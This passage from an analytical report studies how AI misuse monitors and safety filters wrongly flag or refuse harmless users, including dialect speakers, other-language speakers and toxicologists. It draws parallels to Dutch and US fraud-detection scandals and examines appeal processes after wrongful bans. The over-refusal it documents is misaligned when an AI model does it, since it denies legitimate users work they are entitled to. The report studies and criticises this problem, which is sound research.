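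*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) found no detectable effect on refusals in four models when parts of harmless prompts were in Spanish or Chinese. The test had only 50 prompts, and its estimates ranged from 8 points fewer refusals to 6 points more, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### Which conditions cause wrong flags and which cause misses

A group gets more wrong flags if its wording raises the score relative to the threshold, and more misses if its wording lowers it. For African American English, NSFW-T flagged about 17 percentage points more of the harmless prompts and 16 points more of the harmful ones. This is roughly the effect of lowering the threshold for these users alone, whereas OpenAI's service behaved as if the threshold had been raised for them.

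Training data helps determine whether a filter misses harmful requests in other languages or wrongly flags harmless ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes how the company Astroware AI produced both errors while developing its own filter. A filter trained only on English missed many more harmful requests in other languages. In an early attempt to fix this, Astroware translated the harmful training examples but not the harmless ones. The filter then treated non-Latin script as a sign of danger, and rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe.

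A developer that tries to close a gap like Llama Guard's in Igbo could wrongly flag ordinary Igbo speakers. To avoid this, Astroware translated each harmful example, together with a harmless one on the same topic, into 46 languages. It also told the translation models to preserve slang and informality, because they tend to turn everything into polished prose, and a classifier might then learn to judge people by their tone.

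Training only on standard English made Astroware's filter miss harmful requests in other languages, but it made Kim and colleagues' retrained filter wrongly flag harmless requests in dialect. A plausible explanation is that translation removes the English words a filter has learned to associate with harm, whereas a dialect keeps most of them and adds informal expressions that may resemble the harmful examples. Nobody has tested this directly.

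| Condition | More likely error | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful training examples in a language, but no harmless ones | Wrong flags | Early version of *HaloGuard 1.0* |
| English-only training, with requests in another language | Misses | English-only version of *HaloGuard 1.0* |
| Training only on standard English, with requests in a dialect | Wrong flags in the one filter tested this way | Kim and colleagues' retrained filter |
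| User states an identity | More refusals for some identities and models | Haq and Saldías, Poole-Dayan and colleagues |

A model can also detect that a request is harmful and still not refuse it. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) examined models in 23 languages. In languages with less training data, the models refused fewer harmful requests but still answered harmless ones. Their internal activity usually still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but the signal was weaker. A threshold that suits English could therefore be too high for these languages, and a developer could set a separate one for each. The developer would need harmless examples in every language to check that the new thresholds didn't create more wrong flags.

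A miss would let the pharmacist get her answer, but misses leave other Igbo speakers less protected, for example from people who use AI to write false health stories in their language. They also give attackers a reason to switch to Igbo, and a company might then start to treat use of the language as a warning sign.

### Whether topic clusters depend on language

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on about 1,300 invented harmless conversations in each of 15 languages. It assigned 95.4% of the English conversations to the correct broad subject, compared with about 94% for both Arabic and Hindi and 92.7% for Georgian, the lowest figure. These differences are small, and some could be due to chance. The breakdown by language doesn't cover harmful subjects, where Clio was less accurate overall.

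Clio has some protection against grouping people by writing style because it clusters short, model-written summaries instead of the users' own words. In one public example, someone asked "how can solve gpu consume when use trainer.train for finetuning llm". The summary described, without the faulty grammar, a request to reduce graphics processor use while training a language model. Clio then put it in a cluster about developing such models.

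The model could also misunderstand a conversation when summarizing it. Tamkin and colleagues warn that it may misinterpret slang or phrases that depend on context. If it took a slang expression for a threat, the later steps would receive only a clear description of a threat in good English, and staff would have to open the original conversation to notice the mistake.

A cluster can also contain mostly speakers of one language even if Clio groups everyone correctly. Japanese and Chinese speakers, for instance, were more likely than others to discuss elderly care. After a chemical accident in Turkey, a cluster about toxic gases might contain mostly worried Turkish speakers. Staff can display each language's share of a cluster, which could help them recognise this.

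None of this shows how topic clustering treats non-native English. Tamkin and colleagues varied the language of their invented conversations, but Claude wrote the conversations, and the study didn't compare native with non-native writers. Brown and colleagues tested their live monitor on coding and web tasks, which doesn't answer the question either. A direct test would have native and non-native speakers write the same requests in their own words, then compare which clusters the requests landed in and how often the monitor flagged them.

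## What fraud detection shows about learning suspicion from past cases

Astroware's early filter treated Chinese script as a sign of danger because all the Chinese text in its training data was harmful. Government agencies looking for benefit and tax fraud can make a similar mistake about people. Their models learn from records of past investigations, which depend on whom officials chose to investigate as well as on who broke the rules.

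A fraud detection model usually works in a loop. Investigators check some claimants and label each case as fraud or not fraud. The model learns which characteristics distinguish the two and scores other claimants by how much they resemble past fraud cases. Officials then investigate the people with the highest scores, and the results become new labels for the model to learn from.

Journalists, auditors and parliaments have obtained far more detailed records of fraud detection systems than anyone outside an AI company has of a misuse monitor. Unequal treatment can come from the model's inputs, its labels, the target it predicts, or what staff do after seeing the score.

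### How unequal searching keeps itself going

Suppose a benefits agency serves two districts, North and South, each with 10,000 claimants, 5% of whom break the rules. Because of a scandal years ago, the agency investigates 10% of claimants in North and 20% in South, choosing at random within each district.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants who break the rules | 500 | 500 |
| Investigations | 1,000 | 2,000 |
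| Cases of fraud found | 50 | 100 |
| Honest people investigated | 950 | 1,900 |

South has twice as many known cases, though its claimants are no less honest. If the agency divides next year's 3,000 investigations in proportion to the cases it found, it will again carry out 1,000 in North and 2,000 in South, and get the same result. After five such years, its files will contain 250 cases from North and 500 from South, which looks like stronger evidence that South's claimants are less honest.

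Whether a model repeats the mistake depends on how it treats people whom nobody investigated. If it counts them as honest, the fraud rate seems to be 0.5% in North and 1% in South. If it learns only from completed investigations, the rate is 5% in both districts. But learning only from investigations works here only because the agency chose people at random within each district. If investigators in South had followed tips that were right 10% of the time, they would have found 200 cases in 2,000 investigations, and the model would have estimated that people in South were twice as likely to cheat as people in North.

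More data doesn't necessarily correct the imbalance, as Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, prove for a simple model of police patrols. An urn contains one ball for every recorded crime, with a different colour for each district. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the district it represents. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The chance that the next new ball belongs to South is

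$$\frac{n_S \lambda_S}{n_N \lambda_N + n_S \lambda_S}$$

where *n* is the number of balls for a district and λ is the chance of discovering a crime on a patrol there.

If the two districts have the same crime rate, the λs cancel out and the chance equals South's current share of the balls. With 50 balls for North and 100 for South at the start, that share is two-thirds. It drifts at random as the officer adds balls, but there is about a 95% probability that it eventually settles between 59% and 74%, and the officer almost certainly never learns that the crime rates are equal.

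A small real difference in crime can lead to a much larger difference in patrols. Suppose patrols discover crime 10% of the time in North and 11% of the time in South. If South's share of the balls is *s*, the chance that the next new ball belongs to South is 11*s*/(10 + *s*), which is greater than *s* whenever *s* is between 0 and 1. In the long run, nearly every patrol therefore goes to South, although dividing patrols in proportion to crime would send only about 52% there.

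Crimes that residents report weaken the effect, because they enter the records no matter where the officer is, but they don't remove it. Ensign and colleagues show that adjusting the data before it reaches the model can remove it. In the benefits example, the agency could divide the number of cases it finds in each district by the number of investigations there.

### Inputs that stand in for origin

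From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk of fraud. The model used 315 inputs, including age, neighbourhood and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. On average, the city investigated the 1,000 highest-ranked people each year. Some had to send in documents, while inspectors visited others at home and reportedly counted toothbrushes.

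The city later gave journalists the model and its code, and accidentally disclosed the training data too. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes their tests of the model. About 20 of its inputs concerned language. The team made two copies of the data, one in which everyone spoke poor Dutch and one in which everyone spoke it well, and changed nothing else. People were 2.22 times as likely to fall into the high-risk group when their Dutch was poor. When the team changed several characteristics at once, migrant mothers were more than five times as likely as single Dutch men to fall into that group.

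The city concluded that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background, although the proxy was imperfect. Turkish speakers, for example, were underrepresented in the high-risk group. The city had written code to check whether the model singled out particular groups, but confirmed to the journalists that it had never used the code.

Braun and colleagues didn't have the outcomes of the investigations, so they couldn't calculate false-positive rates for people with good and poor Dutch. The model seems to have wrongly flagged many people of every kind. According to the city's own evaluation, it was only 50% better at finding fraud than random selection. Random checks found a rule breach in about 21% of cases, so if "50% better" means one and a half times that rate, about two-thirds of the people the model flagged had done nothing wrong.

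A system can produce the same kind of disparity without learning from past cases. Between 2012 and 2023, DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, looked for students who claimed the higher grant for living away from home while still living with their parents. It gave each student a risk score based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Students on vocational courses, younger students and those living near their parents got higher scores. According to DataGuidance, the Dutch data protection authority found that these factors came from "experience and common sense".

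*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examined the scores of 214,599 students from 2014. The researchers' software used only DUO's three facts. It started with all the students in one cluster and repeatedly split whichever cluster varied most in high-risk ratings. The researchers then estimated each cluster's ethnic make-up from national statistics.

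| Typical students in the cluster | Number | Rated high risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocational students living near their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |
| Students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| University students living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |

The table doesn't show how many students DUO wrongly suspected, because DUO had checked only 3,179 of them. But an AI company that doesn't know its users' occupations could use the method to look for clusters with unusually high flag rates, then have reviewers work out what kind of people each cluster contains.

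Origin was a more direct input in the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, which broke in 2019. Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) reports that the authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families, most of them with migrant backgrounds, of cheating. Officials chose whom to investigate partly by using a machine-learning model, and critics objected that its inputs included whether a claimant was a Dutch national. Braun and colleagues say it is still unclear how much the model contributed, so the scandal is weaker evidence about learned suspicion than the Rotterdam audit.

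### Labels that record how people were chosen

Rotterdam's model learned to penalise people for speaking poor Dutch from roughly 12,700 past investigations. The city had chosen some people to investigate at random, and others because of anonymous tips or in campaigns that targeted groups such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half of the cases in the training data were labelled as fraud, compared with 21% in the random sample.

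Braun and colleagues explain how this could mislead a model even if no official meant to discriminate. Suppose tips uncover fraud more often than campaigns do, and most tips are about women. The model would then associate being a woman with fraud, when the real difference is in how the city found the cases. The team thinks such errors are very likely in Rotterdam's data, but couldn't establish which groups they affected.

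Groups with few past cases are especially vulnerable to being wrongly flagged. The training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample of the same size would have included about 880. Yet age was the model's most important input, and the model gave younger people higher scores. If the city had investigated young people mostly when it already had a strong reason to suspect them, a few dozen cases could have made thousands of other young people look risky.

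A case can also be labeled wrongly because someone didn't respond. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) judges part of its selection system by how many audits end with no change to the tax return. Financial Planning's *Enhancing equity in tax audits* points out that an audit counts as a success when the taxpayer doesn't reply to the audit letter, which people who move often may never receive. A system tuned to this measure may learn to select people who are hard to reach. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has advised the IRS to also calculate the figure without audits where the taxpayer didn't reply.

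An AI company could make the same mistake by treating every ban without an appeal as a confirmed case of misuse. If a wrongly banned toxicologist switched to another provider instead of appealing, the company would label that account as an attacker's in its training data.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam knew about many of these problems and tried to avoid them when designing its own model. The model screened new welfare applications using 15 inputs, none of which explicitly stated a protected characteristic such as gender or ethnic background. Lighthouse Reports, the journalism organisation behind the Rotterdam investigation, analysed the model with the city's cooperation and published its findings in 2025.

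The model predicted whether an application was "investigation worthy". This label recorded a caseworker's judgement that something needed a closer look, and the city admitted that the label was open to interpretation. To test the model, investigators re-examined applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
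| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share flagged among those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Among applicants with nothing to investigate, non-Dutch applicants were much more likely to be flagged than Dutch ones, although flags on non-Dutch applicants were more often correct. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that this conflict between fairness criteria is generally unavoidable. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because an unjustified investigation was the harm it most wanted to spread evenly.

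It did so by changing how much each past case counted in training. Cases worth investigating counted for more if the applicant had a Western nationality and less otherwise. It did the reverse for cases not worth investigating. In the retest, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other people grew.

From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on real applications. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the earlier bias, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations but didn't find problems noticeably more often than caseworkers had, and the city shelved it that November.

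According to Lighthouse Reports, the threshold was probably too low for real applicants, which would explain the extra investigations. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of recipients. Lighthouse Reports found no clear explanation for the reversed bias. An AI developer that uses stored conversations to correct a classifier could also get unexpected results, particularly if its users or their questions have changed since it collected those conversations.

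Abandoning the model didn't give Amsterdam a neutral process either. Before the pilot, its caseworkers had been more likely to wrongly investigate women than men and, apparently, Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

### How the choice of target changed who got audited

The IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race, so Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, inferred it from names and neighbourhoods for about 148 million tax returns, mainly from 2014. They estimate that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. According to an academic estimate in GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), 78% of the disparity came from audits of people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a credit for low- and moderate-income workers.

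To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues needed to know who had underpaid, including people the IRS had never suspected. The IRS audits a random sample of taxpayers almost line by line, and the team used nearly 72,000 of these audits. This let them simulate what would happen if the IRS audited the same share of people claiming the credit but chose them in other ways.

| How the IRS chooses whom to audit | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
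|---|---|---|
| Its actual method | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaim of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaim of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underpayment of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual underpayment of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The rows for actual amounts are benchmarks, since the IRS can't know before an audit what it will find. The disparity reverses when the target changes from wrongly claimed credits to all unpaid tax, so the choice between two seemingly neutral definitions of cheating changes who is selected for audit.

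Most large overclaims of credits involve children. When the simulation selected returns by actual overclaims, 80% included a child or other dependant whom the taxpayer wasn't entitled to claim. Selecting by total underpayment instead produced a group in which 86% had underreported business income, often by so much that they appeared poor enough to qualify for the credit. Wrongly claiming a dependant was more common among Black claimants, while the people with the very largest underpayments were disproportionately not Black.

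The broader target would also have recovered more money per audit. Returns selected by predicted total underpayment averaged $10,164 in unreported tax, compared with $5,952 for those selected by predicted overclaims. But a business audit costs more than a letter asking for proof that a child lives with the taxpayer. The US Treasury's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) says outside political pressure to crack down on overpayments also influenced how IRS staff set up the algorithms.

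The target doesn't explain the whole gap. If the IRS could choose audits by actual overclaims, it would audit Black claimants about 1.9 times as often as others. Choosing by predicted overclaims raises the ratio to 2.6. Missing data may be part of the reason. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by TIGTA, the inspector general who oversees the IRS, states that the IRS uses parents' Social Security numbers to check whether a claimant can claim a child. Those numbers are missing more often for Black and Hispanic fathers than for white ones, and the IRS believes such missing data probably raised the audit rate for Black taxpayers.

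By May 2025 the IRS had cut the number of these audits and introduced a new scoring model. It had also started a trial of a second model, aimed at business expenses, and planned a trial of a third. But TIGTA found that the IRS had set no measurable goals for reducing the disparity.

Developers of misuse monitors also choose a target to predict. A biology monitor could predict whether a request concerns a dangerous organism, or whether the answer would give an attacker help that is hard to find elsewhere. A monitor trained on the first target would flag most virologists, while one trained on the second would flag far fewer, even if both were equally accurate. Anthropic changed the target in this sense when it allowed Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which helped programmers in a way that better training data alone could not have.

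### What staff did with the score

Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that DUO's algorithm was twice as likely to give a high-risk rating to students with a non-European background as to students of Dutch descent. According to Holstege and colleagues, staff then used the risk category and a set of operational instructions to choose whom to investigate. The staff's choices could have widened or narrowed the gap between the two groups.

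The inspectors made many mistakes. Cursor's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reports that students won one in four of the court cases about repaying the grant, and that 98% of the cases involved a student with a migration background. Being twice as likely to get a high-risk rating can't easily explain such a large share, so later steps may have added to the disparity. But the 98% figure covers only disputes that reached court, so it doesn't show how much the staff's choices contributed.

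The Dutch government has since decided to reverse every fine and repayment demand that came from the risk-based checks between 2012 and June 2023. In an April 2026 letter to parliament, *Studiefinanciering* (Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, 2026), the education minister accepts that the state is liable for the harm. The minister plans to offer €500 to each of the about 12,000 students whom DUO visited but did not penalise, and €2,000 plus interest to each of the about 10,000 it visited and penalised. Some of the penalised students really were living with their parents, but the minister considers the evidence against them unlawfully obtained.

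Since June 2023, DUO has chosen students for checks at random. It wants to develop a new risk model, but it can't safely learn from the thousands of results left by a decade of selective checks. The ministry's *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2026) says DUO doesn't have enough clean, reliable data from past checks to validate a new model.

Reviewers at an AI company could add a disparity that doesn't show up in the classifier's error rates. If they can see which country an account connects from, they may investigate a virologist in Tehran more readily than one in Toronto with the same score. To detect this, the company would have to compare both which users get flagged and what happens to them afterward.

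### What discrimination law covers

European law classes DUO's practice as indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule disproportionately disadvantages people with a protected characteristic. Holstege and colleagues cite as an example a 2012 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on Spanish pension rules that disadvantaged part-time workers, more than 80% of whom were women. An organisation can defend such a rule by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

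The corresponding American doctrine is disparate impact. It dates from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that had required a school diploma without showing that the jobs called for one. The doctrine applies mainly in areas such as employment and housing, so it may not cover how an AI company treats its customers. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to give enforcing the doctrine low priority.

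Which group bears the burden matters a great deal under both systems. The main characteristics protected by European law include ethnicity, sex, religion, disability, age, sexual orientation and nationality, but not occupation. A toxicologist whom a monitor blocks a hundred times as often as other people would therefore usually have no discrimination claim based on occupation alone.

Governments may have a broader duty to treat people equally. Article 20 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights says that everyone is equal before the law, without listing particular groups. In PrivacyWeb's *DUO discrimineerde met risicoscore fraudeaanpak*, the Dutch data protection authority likewise argues that any unjustified distinction between people is discrimination. On that view, vocational students could object to DUO's scores whatever their ethnic background. A private company is generally freer to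 choose which professions it serves.

Non-native speakers have a stronger legal position because language can stand in for ethnic or national origin. Braun and colleagues cite the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which found that rating people as high risk because of their language is indirect discrimination by origin. The EU's Racial Equality Directive covers services offered to the public as well as employment. If a misuse monitor wrongly flagged speakers of one language much more often than others, its developer would probably have to show that the disparity was necessary for safety. This would be difficult if there were an easy fix, such as adding a few dialect examples to the training data, as Kim and colleagues did.

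A topic can also stand in for a protected characteristic. Questions about Hamas are likely to come disproportionately from Palestinians and other Arabic speakers, so a monitor that treats the subject as suspicious could disadvantage them even if it ignores language. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this argument against an AI company.

Proving such a claim requires data that companies often lack. European privacy law restricts collecting data on ethnicity, and the EU's AI Act makes only a narrow exception for detecting and correcting bias. The IRS has to infer race from names and addresses, and DUO relied on national statistics. An AI company that knows only a user's email address would find either method harder to use.

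### How far the comparison holds

Fraud investigations usually end in a finding that someone can check, such as whether a child lived with the taxpayer for more than half the year. The DUO cases show that such findings can still be wrong, but a student can at least produce a rental contract. With a misuse flag, the dispute is often over what the user intended to do with the answer, as with the scientists Anthropic banned without knowing their aims. A "misuse" label may therefore be more like Amsterdam's "investigation worthy" than a proven case of fraud.

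Attackers are also much rarer than people who break benefit rules. In Rotterdam, 1,000 random checks would find about 210 breaches. In the invented AI service with 20 attackers among 1,000,000 users, 1,000 random checks would have about a 2% chance of finding even one. The IRS uses random checks to learn what tax cheats are like, but an AI company would find too few attackers to do the same. The company can still use random checks to estimate how often it wrongly flags innocent people, since a random sample of toxicologists would include plenty of innocent people.

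Learning from past cases could be riskier when attackers are rare. If the invented service retrained its classifier on everyone its monitor had flagged, without reviewing the flags, 37% of the "harmful" examples would come from adjacent users such as toxicologists and about 1% from attackers. Careful review would help, but the service would have only 18 confirmed attackers, and if three of them happened to be microbiologists, the whole profession could look suspicious.

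It isn't clear that AI companies train their monitors this way. Anthropic says staff produced the training data for its biology classifier from written rules, which would keep past bans from directly shaping the next version. Those rules could still reflect earlier suspicions, as DUO's did. A loop could also form around an individual account. OpenAI applies extra checks to accounts with many risky-looking biology requests, and closer checking may produce more flags, which then seem to justify the checking.

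Nearly all the evidence from fraud detection concerns ethnicity, sex and income, so it can't show how large the gap is between toxicologists and other users of an AI service. The IRS study comes closest to addressing occupation, because changing the target there moved audits from parents towards people who run their own businesses, a group defined partly by their work.

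## What a flag leads to and how a wrong one is reversed

Students whom DUO accused of fraud could challenge the decision in court, but a toxicologist whom an AI company wrongly flags will usually have to start with the company's own appeal form. She may not know which of her questions triggered the flag.

Her case could lead to a refusal, a warning, a ban or, at worst, a report to the police. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company typically warns the user or blocks the reply, and it bans people only for egregious behaviour in very limited circumstances.

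### From a refusal to a ban

Software can refuse a request or send it to a weaker model without any employee reviewing the request. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists the enforcement actions that users can appeal, including warnings, limits on sharing and loss of access. Refusals aren't on the list, so if the toxicologist's question is refused, her main remedy is to reword it.

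In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a post mainly about violence, OpenAI says that trained staff assess accounts and conversations in context after a monitor flags them. They consider the exchange that set off the monitor, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour. They can then dismiss the flag, find a violation or send the case for closer review. In its general moderation policy, however, OpenAI says only that staff "may review" flagged content, so a user can't be sure that a person has looked at a particular flag.

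A warning gives users a chance to change their behavior before they lose the account. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* lists trying to get around safety filters and abnormal patterns of use among the common reasons. A toxicologist who keeps rewording a refused question could seem to be trying to get around the filters, and a laboratory's thousands of automated queries could look abnormal. Users can contest a warning through a link in the notification email.

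Users can email Anthropic to challenge a warning. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, warnings to businesses that connect their own software to Claude depend on how much apparent misuse accumulates across the whole account. One toxicologist's questions could therefore contribute to a warning for all her colleagues.

When OpenAI bans someone, it may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. It says only that it "may notify" users of the details and reasons. When someone appeals, OpenAI asks for their account identifiers and any relevant context about their usage. The toxicologist could name her hospital and explain her investigation, but if the notice didn't identify the conversation, she would have to guess which context was relevant.

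Users must log in to reach Anthropic's appeal form, and banned users can still do so. If Anthropic has paused a whole organisation because of unusual activity, a member whose own account is in good standing can ask for a review on the same site.

According to OpenAI's *UK Online Safety Act*, the company aims to finish reviewing appeals within 10 business days, though complex cases can take longer. That could be too slow for someone investigating a hospital death.

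Neither company says on its appeal pages how long it keeps the record of a flag, or whether a successful appeal erases it. OpenAI considers past and repeated violations when it chooses a sanction, so if a wrong flag stays on the toxicologist's account, the next one will look like a repeat violation.

### When a company tells the police

OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Investigators first assess each case against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI doesn't require the user to have mentioned a target, a method or a date, because someone planning violence may leave those details out. But details such as a named victim can help to distinguish a plan from a question asked for work.

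Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company released that figure without the number of arrests or charges, the countries involved or a comparison with earlier quarters. Without the outcomes, nobody outside OpenAI can estimate the precision of the referrals. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but it hasn't committed to including a breakdown of referrals.

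One case that OpenAI cited as evidence of success is still in dispute. Rijo relays a news report that police in Brazil accused a farmer of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his son and attack police officers. Authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the investigators lacked part of the context that OpenAI says its own reviewers use.

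Companies also face pressure to report more people. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologising to the Canadian community of Tumbler Ridge for not alerting police to an account the company had banned. A lower threshold for referrals might prevent some attacks, but it would send more innocent people's conversations to the police.

There is less information about Anthropic. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 15,079 reports the company made about child sexual abuse in the first half of the year and describes how the company handles governments' requests for data. The document gives no count of reports to police about other dangers.

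### Why a reviewer may repeat the monitor's mistake

A second opinion is most useful when it draws on different evidence. A reviewer can read parts of the conversation that the monitor may not have considered, but won't find the toxicologist's employment contract there to confirm her job. The reviewer also knows that the monitor has flagged her, and may read an ambiguous sentence with that in mind. When Anthropic mistakenly suspended the Argentine company Belo, the notice said that staff had validated the automated signals.

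Reviewers should find it easier to correct a misreading than an innocent match. They can easily see that a flagged CV is harmless, but an innocent question about undetectable poisons still looks alarming. In the invented service with 1,000,000 users, the monitor wrongly flagged 600 adjacent users and 998 others. If reviewers upheld half of the wrong flags on adjacent users and 5% of those on everyone else, and the company banned every user whose flag was upheld, it would wrongly ban 300 adjacent users and about 50 others.

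| Group | Wrong flags | Share upheld | Wrong bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent users | 600 | 50% | 300 |
| Everyone else | 998 | 5% | 50 |

Review cleared 78% of the innocent people who were flagged, but adjacent users' share of the mistakes rose from 38% of wrong flags to 86% of wrong bans. A company could therefore greatly reduce its errors by adding human review, yet have most of the remaining errors fall on toxicologists and penetration testers.

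Reviewers are also more likely to learn that they cleared an attacker than that they banned an innocent user. An attack may make the news, but the company may never learn that a toxicologist it banned was innocent, because her account shows no further activity. A careful reviewer who learns only from known mistakes could become steadily stricter.

Automating the appeal doesn't solve this problem, since a model that applies the same rules to the same text is likely to reach the same answer. *ChatGPT deactivates accounts without warning, even Pro* (2026), from a VPN review site, collects complaints from November 2026, including one from a member of OpenAI's access programme for security specialists. One user had two appeals rejected within minutes and concluded that nobody could have read them. Another said OpenAI had closed their account because it was linked to a previously banned one, but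 that they had no other accounts. OpenAI hadn't explained the bans when the article appeared, so it isn't known whether they were mistakes.

### What happened after mass errors at OpenAI, Meta, Discord and Google

Several companies wrongly suspended users in 2026 for reasons that, as far as anyone has established, had nothing to do with the topics the users asked about. These cases are useful evidence about appeals because in some of them the company admitted its mistake.

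On 5 June, OpenAI suspended some accounts in error. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) preserves the company's status updates. OpenAI began investigating at 1:26 pm and acknowledged the wrongful suspensions about two hours later. It declared its services recovered at 4:09 pm but was still finding more affected users that evening. It did not publish how many accounts were affected or why.

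Appealing quickly may have been a disadvantage. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support* (Madbaron, 2026), a user of OpenAI's forum describes appealing at once and being rejected, while people who waited had their accounts restored. Staff replied that this account was banned the day before the mass error and that specialists had reviewed it manually, so the ban may not have been one of the mistakes. But they confirmed that support can't reverse a final appeal decision or start a second review. According to an email the user quotes, this holds even for an appeal reviewed before a broader fix was in place.

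In *Account Deactivated*, another forum user, rvarella, reported getting a ban email on the day of the error and then an automated rejection of their appeal. A staff member suggested appealing again, but the user said the system wouldn't allow it. Staff later said the appropriate team had reviewed the account, the outcome stood, and they could give no further information. The user had no way to answer the accusation, whether or not the ban was correct.

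Meta said in March that it would give AI more responsibility for judging accounts and handling appeals. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) relays New York Times reporting on Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. Meta accused her of fraud and deception, and a week after she appealed, it told her she couldn't request another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals.

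Meta replies that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. It also says that its older tools banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about, so those cases are weak evidence against the new ones. But a lower error rate doesn't help people whose appeals fail. Hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a community group in New York, and Meta then banned them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta's staff, but got the accounts back only after the newspaper intervened.

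Washenko (2026), in *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May*, reported in July that a bug in the chat service's safety systems may have led to about 8,200 mistaken bans since May 2026. Mistakes with a common technical cause are relatively easy to correct, because the company can find every affected account and restore them all, including those of people who never appealed. But when a monitor flags toxicologists' questions as its designers intended, there is no bug to trace, so each toxicologist has to make their own case.

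Publicity may have helped one Google user recover his account. On 28 November a developer called Noah posted that Google had banned his account while he was completing an identity check for its coding tool, Antigravity. Millions of people saw the post, a Google DeepMind employee publicly promised a fix, and Noah had the account back within a day. Sharma (2026) reports in *A Google account ban just went viral* that Google blamed a system that looks for hijacked accounts and said the ban had nothing to do with AI use. The company says that when someone misuses Gemini, its AI model, it normally warns them first and then disables only that service. Sharma points out that most people in Noah's position have only the appeal form.

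### Why reversal counts understate the errors

Anthropic publishes more about its bans than OpenAI does on its main transparency page. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives figures for government requests and child-safety reports, but none for bans, appeals or reversals. OpenAI publishes separate data on content moderation in the EU. The table combines Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) with the company's later reports.

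| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reports 35,000 appeals and 690,000 bans for the first half of 2025, a period the table leaves out. That is about 5 appeals per 100 bans.

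Appeals against Anthropic's account bans became about three times as likely to succeed between late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic doesn't explain the change. It may have made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously or corrected one large error. The figures cover bans for every reason, including signing up from an unsupported country, so they can't show how often people lose accounts because of the topics they ask about.

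The 42,000 reversals amount to 0.37% of the bans in early 2026. That would be close to the share of wrong bans only if nearly everyone whom Anthropic wrongly banned had appealed and won. Let *a* be the share of wrongly banned people who appeal and *r* the share of their appeals that succeed. If every reversal was correct, then

$$\text{wrong bans} = \frac{\text{reversals}}{a \times r}$$

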